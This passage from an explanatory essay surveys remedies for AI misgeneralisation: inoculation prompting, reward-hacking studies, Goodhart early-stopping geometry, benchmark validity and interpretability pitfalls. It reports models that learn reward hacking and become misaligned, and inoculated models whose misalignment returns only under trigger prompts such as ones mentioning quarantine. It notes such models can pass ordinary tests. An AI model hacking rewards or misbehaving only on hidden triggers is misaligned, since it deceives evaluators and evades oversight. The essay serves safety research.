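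Another of their datasets resembles the X-ray example. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training, and the test data reversed this pattern. An instruction to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. An instruction that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. The remedy, like Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining of a network's final layer, works well if somebody already knows which feature is misleading.

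An inoculation prompt's wording also affects how well it works. When the training data encouraged a model to agree with its user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was a much better inoculation than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing instructions that strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they checked, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment fail to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because models refuse harmful requests.

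### Does the unwanted behaviour go away?

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, is another source of emergent misalignment besides insecure code. An Anthropic study from November 2025 linked the two in production reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that models that learned to hack their reward were more misaligned than those that never did. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the hacking models scored about as well as models that had never hacked.

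The paper also reports an attempt to teach this reassurance in advance by fine-tuning a model on artificial documents. The model asserted that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, but it still became misaligned. Getting a model to state the right assumption is therefore not enough to change how it generalises.

A more serious weakness is that some system prompts can still produce broad misalignment in inoculated models. Tan and colleagues saw this with "You write insecure code", a prompt they had not used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only with such triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measures the effect for a variant that puts an invented word for "quarantine" in the training prompts. The model's misalignment score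 was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Prompts that denied being in quarantine often raised misalignment too.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour tended to put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models, but it fits the view that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default without removing it. Developers who rely on inoculation are assuming that people will rarely put the model back in that state.

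### When to stop optimising a proxy

If nobody can correct a proxy, developers can at least optimise it less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop optimising. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A policy's total reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, the one in which total reward rises fastest.

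Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, both rewards rise at first. But the policy eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to turn and move along it. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Suppose the true reward's direction is at most 30° from the proxy's, and we scale both rewards so that moving one unit in either reward's direction raises that reward by 1. The table shows the gain per unit of distance as the policy moves along successive faces.

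| Angle between movement and proxy | Gain in proxy | Worst possible change in true reward | Best possible change in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00 | +0.87 | +1.00 |
| 50° | 0.64 | +0.17 | +0.94 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | +0.77 |

The worst case becomes negative when the angle of movement exceeds 60°, because adding 30° then takes it past 90°. The gain in the proxy is then below 0.5, the sine of 30°. This gives Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, which is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its initial rate, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. They prove that, if this bound holds, the true reward cannot fall before training stops.

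The experiments testing the rule used small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The table shows why, since its last row is a loss in the worst case but a large gain in the best case. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% figure does not estimate how often proxies written by people go wrong.

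The rule replaces many unknown facts about human goals with one number, θ. If developers set it too low, the result can be as bad as optimising without a limit. They could estimate θ by asking experts to score some policies. These scores would serve the same purpose as Gao and colleagues' gold standard. For a large system, estimating even the frequencies takes a lot of resources. The guarantee is still useful because it covers every true reward within the chosen angle, whereas a penalty based on KL divergence can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

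### Measuring the right thing

Checking whether a remedy worked requires a test, and the choice of test brings in its own assumptions. Wichers and colleagues ran each program on the test shown in the question and on two hidden ones. If they had used only the visible test, programs that passed it by cheating would have been scored as correct.

The inoculated model trained with the invented word would get a much lower misalignment score on a benchmark that used only ordinary prompts than on one that mentioned quarantine. Both scores would be accurate, but neither alone would describe the model's misalignment in general. To choose between the scores or average them, evaluators must judge which prompts the model will be given in use. In terms Jacobs and Wallach borrow from social science, a test with only ordinary prompts lacks content validity if people will also use the model in simulations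 and sandboxes.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that standard testing is insufficient for widely used general systems because of underdetermination, which the Kepler and Newton networks illustrate well. Better benchmarks can rule out particular substitutes for the intended target, such as cheating on a visible test, but only those that somebody has thought to include. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want a science of how the structure of training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that internal structure determines its behaviour on new inputs, though they accept that this may prove intractable.

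### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by studying its internal activity. Lee and colleagues used a simple form of interpretability to choose between heads without collecting new labels. They took an image of a handwritten digit beside a vehicle and used a standard technique to highlight the region that most influenced each head's answer. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. They knew they wanted the head that relied on the vehicle, so one training image was enough to choose it.

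This shows how useful inspection can be when people know what to look for, but the highlighted regions also need interpreting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which such maps still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

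Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random parameters and recorded its activity on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on this activity could still distinguish positive from negative reviews to some extent, probably because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier can learn which numbers go with "awful". Finding a concept in a network's activity therefore does not show that the network learned the concept or uses it.

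Comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network removes some of these errors, and Méloux and colleagues recommend it as a minimum. They think the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. Researchers can change a network's activity to see what happens, but large networks often contain several routes to the same answer, so disabling a part that seems essential may have little effect. Researchers then choose between the remaining explanations using biases they rarely test. The same underdetermination arises in training, where different functions can fit the same data.

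Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they object that Andrews's view of machine learning as induction treats a network as a black box. If we see only inputs and outputs, they argue, we can trust a prediction only on grounds such as the network's track record. They think that networks which generalise contain an implicit explanation of their own behaviour. They call an account of a network faithful if each step of the account matches the corresponding internal activity, so predicting the right answers is not enough.

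This improves on testing outputs, because checking an account against every step gives far more opportunities to find it wrong. But interpretability still depends on theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers have to posit features they cannot observe directly, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. They also say that the whole project depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. And their definition of faithfulness applies to a particular distribution of inputs, so an account that matches a network's activity on every film from Hospitals A and B could still fail at Hospital C if the films there activate a part of the network that was inactive on the earlier films.

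### Which assumptions disappear?

The table lists what each remedy still requires people to know, with one way to investigate it.

| Remedy | What people still have to know | A way to investigate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreeing heads | The misleading feature stops working in the unlabelled inputs | Collect inputs from another source and see whether the heads disagree there |
| Invariant methods | The intended feature is stable across environments and the misleading one is not | Leave one environment out of training and test on it |
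| Inoculation prompting | Which unwanted trait the model would learn | Test with prompts that resemble those used in training |
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between proxy and true reward | Ask experts to score a sample of policies |
| Interpretability | Which concepts to look for, and what counts as finding one | Repeat the analysis on a randomised network |

Labelling a separating case comes closest to removing an assumption. Once a radiologist confirms disease on a film with a lesion and no mark, the team has evidence that "mark" is the wrong rule, which it previously had to assume. The team still relies on the radiologist's label and on future films being similar, but it already needed both assumptions.

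The other remedies mostly replace one assumption with another. That can be a large improvement, because experts can debate whether 30° is a safe limit and collect evidence, while a preference that a network acquired by accident is hard to examine. Inoculation prompting, however, can make an assumption harder to examine. A model that misbehaves on ordinary questions will probably fail its first test, but one that misbehaves only when a prompt mentions quarantine may pass every test until one includes that word.
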